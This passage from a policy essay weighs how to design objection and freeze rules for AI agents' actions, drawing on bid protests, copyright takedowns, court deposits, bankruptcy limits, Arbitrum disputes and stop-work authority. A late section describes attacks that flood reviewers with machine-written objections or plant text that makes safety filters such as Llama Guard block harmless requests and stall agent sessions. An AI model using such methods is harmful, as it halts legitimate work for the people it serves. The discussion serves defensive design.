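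In a hypothetical case, the government pays an incumbent $30,000 a day, of which $3,000 is profit, and a baseless protest costs the incumbent $40,500 in legal work and filing fees. If GAO dismisses the protest after 23 days, the incumbent has made $69,000 in profit and comes out $28,500 ahead. With the 5 per cent penalty, it forfeits $34,500 and ends up $6,000 worse off. But a weak protest just plausible enough to last 100 days earns $300,000 in profit and carries no penalty.

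GAO therefore limits abuse largely by dismissing protests early. In the ten years to 2024, it fully examined 5,797 protests in an average of 78 days and closed another 10,945 early, in an average of 23 days. It usually dismisses speculative protests before the agency has to produce its records, and has proposed to state more clearly that allegations must be credible and supported by evidence. Bartolanzo and Dolman argue in *The 5 Percent Squeeze* that the new penalty could still disproportionately discourage legitimate protests.

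A freeze can also last longer because the reviewer stops working. According to its annual report for fiscal year 2026, GAO stopped work on 249 open cases for 43 days during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and extended its deadlines to match. An incumbent working under a stay could have gained six weeks of business without doing anything to prolong the stay.

Strict conditions for a freeze can hurt an objector who is right. In 2024 ATP Gov protested against an Air Force order for satellite terminals, but too late for the automatic stay. GAO found that the winner's product had not met the stated requirements. By then the winner had been working for months, and the Air Force refused to reopen the competition because of the cost and delay. ATP Gov got back only what it had spent on the protest.

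Two milder measures may have reduced protests. GAO introduced a $350 filing fee in 2018, since raised to $500, and the Defense Department began giving losing bidders fuller explanations. Protests fell by 31 per cent between 2018 and 2024, and those against the Defense Department fell by 40 per cent. GAO can't say how much either change contributed. For an agent's notices, explanations look better than fees, because a colleague who can see that billing last read the database three years ago may not need to object.

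### Copyright takedowns

Objecting is even easier under American copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website avoids liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a notice. The sender has to identify the work and the upload and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but doesn't have to provide proof. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender has gone to court.

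A false notice can therefore silence someone for at least two weeks. In October 2008, with the election weeks away, John McCain's presidential campaign complained to YouTube that it couldn't wait that long for its videos to be restored.

The penalty is weak, so s is close to zero in the incentive formula. A sender owes damages only for knowingly misrepresenting something important. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider whether the use is lawful, but that an honest belief that it is unlawful protects them even if the belief is unreasonable.

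In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample from 108 million takedown requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's search engine. About 4.2 per cent targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question, which would be some 4.5 million requests in the whole set. More than a quarter raised questions about their validity, though a questionable request isn't necessarily wrong. In a separate sample from Google's image search, 70 per cent were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of those requests.

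Website staff told the researchers that users rarely send counter-notices, partly because they fear a lawsuit. A company that relies on complaints to count needless freezes would likewise underestimate the number of freezes that were needless.

Later evidence points to deliberate abuse where anyone can file. YouTube reported that in the first half of 2021, abusive requests targeted more than 8 per cent of the videos named in its public removal form. The rate was far lower for its tools for approved copyright owners, but smaller creators may not qualify for them. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had opened at least 65 accounts and used false notices to remove competitors' pages from its search results. The notices covered more than 117,000 web addresses.

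### Deposits

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, someone who asks an American federal court for an injunction normally has to provide security first. The judge sets an amount to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. Unlike a fine, the security doesn't require proof of bad faith, and it compensates whoever had to wait.

Requiring a deposit also keeps out people without money. Judges often set a token amount, or none, when a poor person or a public-interest group sues. The other side then bears the risk of a wrongful injunction, because it can usually recover no more than the deposit. In March 2025 President Trump told government lawyers to demand security from those seeking injunctions against the government, and critics feared that this would price challengers out of court.

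With a $500 deposit, equal to the cost of one day's delay, the supplier would risk $500 to gain $300. But the colleague's objection has only a 10.8 per cent chance of being correct, so if she forfeited the deposit whenever she was wrong, she would lose an average of $446 of her own money to protect the company. Deposits therefore suit outside companies and the agents that represent them much better than employees.

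### Repeat filers

Filing for bankruptcy in the United States automatically stops most creditors from collecting, which can halt the forced sale of a house. Some debtors used to file just before a sale, let the court dismiss the case, and file again before the next one. Since 2005, section 362(c) of the Bankruptcy Code has reduced the protection for individuals who file again within a year of a dismissal. After one dismissed case, the protection ends 30 days into the new case unless the debtor persuades the court that she filed in good faith. After two, it doesn't begin unless the debtor applies for it and the court orders it.

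A dismissed case doesn't prove abuse, since the debtor may have missed a payment after losing her job. Courts also disagree about how much of the protection ends after the 30 days. The rule also doesn't stop people from taking turns filing, as when a debtor transfers part of the house to a relative who then files. If a court finds such a scheme, section 362(d)(4) lets it lift the protection from the house, generally for two years, no matter who files.

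For agents, the company has to be careful about what it counts. If it withdrew the automatic freeze from everyone whose first three objections failed, it would withdraw it from about 71 per cent of honest colleagues, because each of their objections has an 89.2 per cent chance of being wrong:

0.892³ ≈ 0.71

Suppose colleagues lose the power to freeze an action after three objections, counting only those without any reasonable basis, as Section 875 does. If reviewers judge 5 per cent of honest objections to be baseless, about one honest colleague in 8,000 would lose that power after making three objections. Someone whose objections are baseless 80 per cent of the time would have about a 50 per cent chance of losing it.

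The company should also count objections per person or business rather than per agent, since anyone can create another agent in seconds. If people keep using new accounts to object to the same deletion, the reviewer needs a power like the one in section 362(d)(4) to stop further automatic freezes of that deletion unless somebody brings new evidence.

### A limit on total delay

Arbitrum, a blockchain network, processes transactions and then posts the results to Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Others have about 6.4 days to dispute a result before it becomes final. Under Arbitrum's old rules, an attacker willing to lose a deposit on each dispute could keep delaying a result by starting one dispute after another. Arbitrum therefore let only approved participants post and dispute results.

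In February 2025, Arbitrum switched to a protocol called BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) and opened the dispute process to everyone. Disputes now run in parallel. Each claim has a clock that runs in its favour while nobody answers it, so an opponent can't stall by staying silent, and adding more false claims doesn't restart the clock. In the worst case, disputes take about two dispute periods, or 13 days, plus a short grace period.

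Posting a result, or a rival to it, on the main Arbitrum network requires a deposit of 3,600 ether, worth almost $10 million at the launch. Participants get the deposit back if they posted the correct result and forfeit it if they defended a false one. Few people have that much money, so BoLD lets participants pool their funds to make a deposit.

BoLD can settle every dispute with certainty because the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of a calculation, and Ethereum repeats that step. No program can settle in this way whether billing will need a database next month, so a company that confiscated deposits as strictly as BoLD does would sometimes punish people who were right.

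The limit on total delay is easier to borrow. A company could cap automatic freezes at a total of three days per deletion, however many people object. But someone who wants the deletion to go through could use up those days with silly objections before billing has read the notice. So the limit should apply only to automatic freezes, and the reviewer should still be able to extend the hold for a new and credible reason.

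### Objections made by machines

An AI model can write 10,000 different objections for very little money. At $100 per review, answering them would cost the company $1 million, and a reviewer who decides ten a day would need about four years. The flood can also do harm when freezes expire before anyone reviews the objections. If contested deletions of backed-up data then go ahead, the few correct objections expire with the rest. If the harness instead cancels unrecoverable deletions, the flood blocks those deletions entirely.

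The harness can merge all objections to the same deletion into one freeze and one review. In 2023, GAO similarly combined dozens of protests over one health department procurement into a single decision. Merging can hide a reason that only one objection raises, such as next week's invoices, so the harness should show the reviewer each distinct reason.

Merging objections doesn't help against 10,000 objections to 10,000 different actions. The harness could limit each person, including any agents that act for them, to three open freezes. Further objections would still reach the reviewer but wouldn't stop anything by themselves. The limit would hurt an employee who discovers that an agent has scheduled twelve wrong deletions, unless she can freeze all twelve with one objection.

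If objecting agents have to cite a log entry, a program can look for it within seconds and dismiss the objection if the entry doesn't exist. An attacker can still cite real but irrelevant entries. The program may also dismiss a good objection over a mistyped date, so the objector should get one chance to correct the citation.

Attackers can also trigger false objections from a company's own safety checks. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao showed that inserting short, harmless-looking text into users' requests could make the safety filter Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97 per cent of them. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, describes a related attack in which one planted document could make a system that answers questions from a collection of documents refuse to answer a particular question. Neither study tested checks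 on an agent's tool calls, and newer filters may resist these attacks.

The same method could make an agent's automated check repeatedly freeze legitimate actions. Claude Code ends an unattended session after three blocks in a row, so hostile text that reached the check might stop a job. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding web pages and files from the check. Cursor's check can open project files, so it may be more exposed.

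If a check that normally blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless calls suddenly blocks half of them, the harness should alert a person and send unrecoverable actions directly to them. It should not switch the check off, because an attacker may have caused the blocks for that purpose.

### Penalties and honest objectors

Every penalty for abuse risks silencing people who have something important to report. In 2013, Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The Supreme Court noted in 2017 that the remaining claims had succeeded less often than claims did before the fees, which suggests that the fees had not mainly deterred weak claims. It struck the fees down as a barrier to justice.

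Junior employees may keep quiet even when there is no penalty for objecting. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can have too few objections before it adds any such penalty.

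Dangerous industries try to overcome this fear with *stop-work authority*, the right of any worker to halt a job that looks unsafe. American regulators have required it on offshore oil and gas facilities since the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. It works as an automatic freeze. Everyone there must be able to stop work that creates an imminent danger "without fear of reprisal", so there is no penalty for an honest mistake. The work restarts only when the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed.

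A formal right to stop work isn't enough. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, gave its workers that right. But in a survey about a month before the explosion, 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. The survey doesn't prove that fear kept anyone from stopping work on the night of the explosion, which killed 11 people.

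Toyota makes stopping the line less daunting by ensuring that most false alarms cause little disruption. An assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation. Likewise, a mistaken objection causes little disruption when the data is backed up, because the hold lasts only one hour.

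Rig and factory workers rarely gain from stopping a job, so their experience is a poor guide to how suppliers or rival companies would use a freeze. This difference supports separate rules for employees and outside businesses. An outside business with money at stake can put down a deposit and lose it if its objection is baseless. The colleague who asks about billing should pay nothing if she is wrong, and should hear what the reviewer found so that her next objection is better informed. The company should discipline her only if she knew her objection was false, and somebody outside the data team should decide whether she knew.
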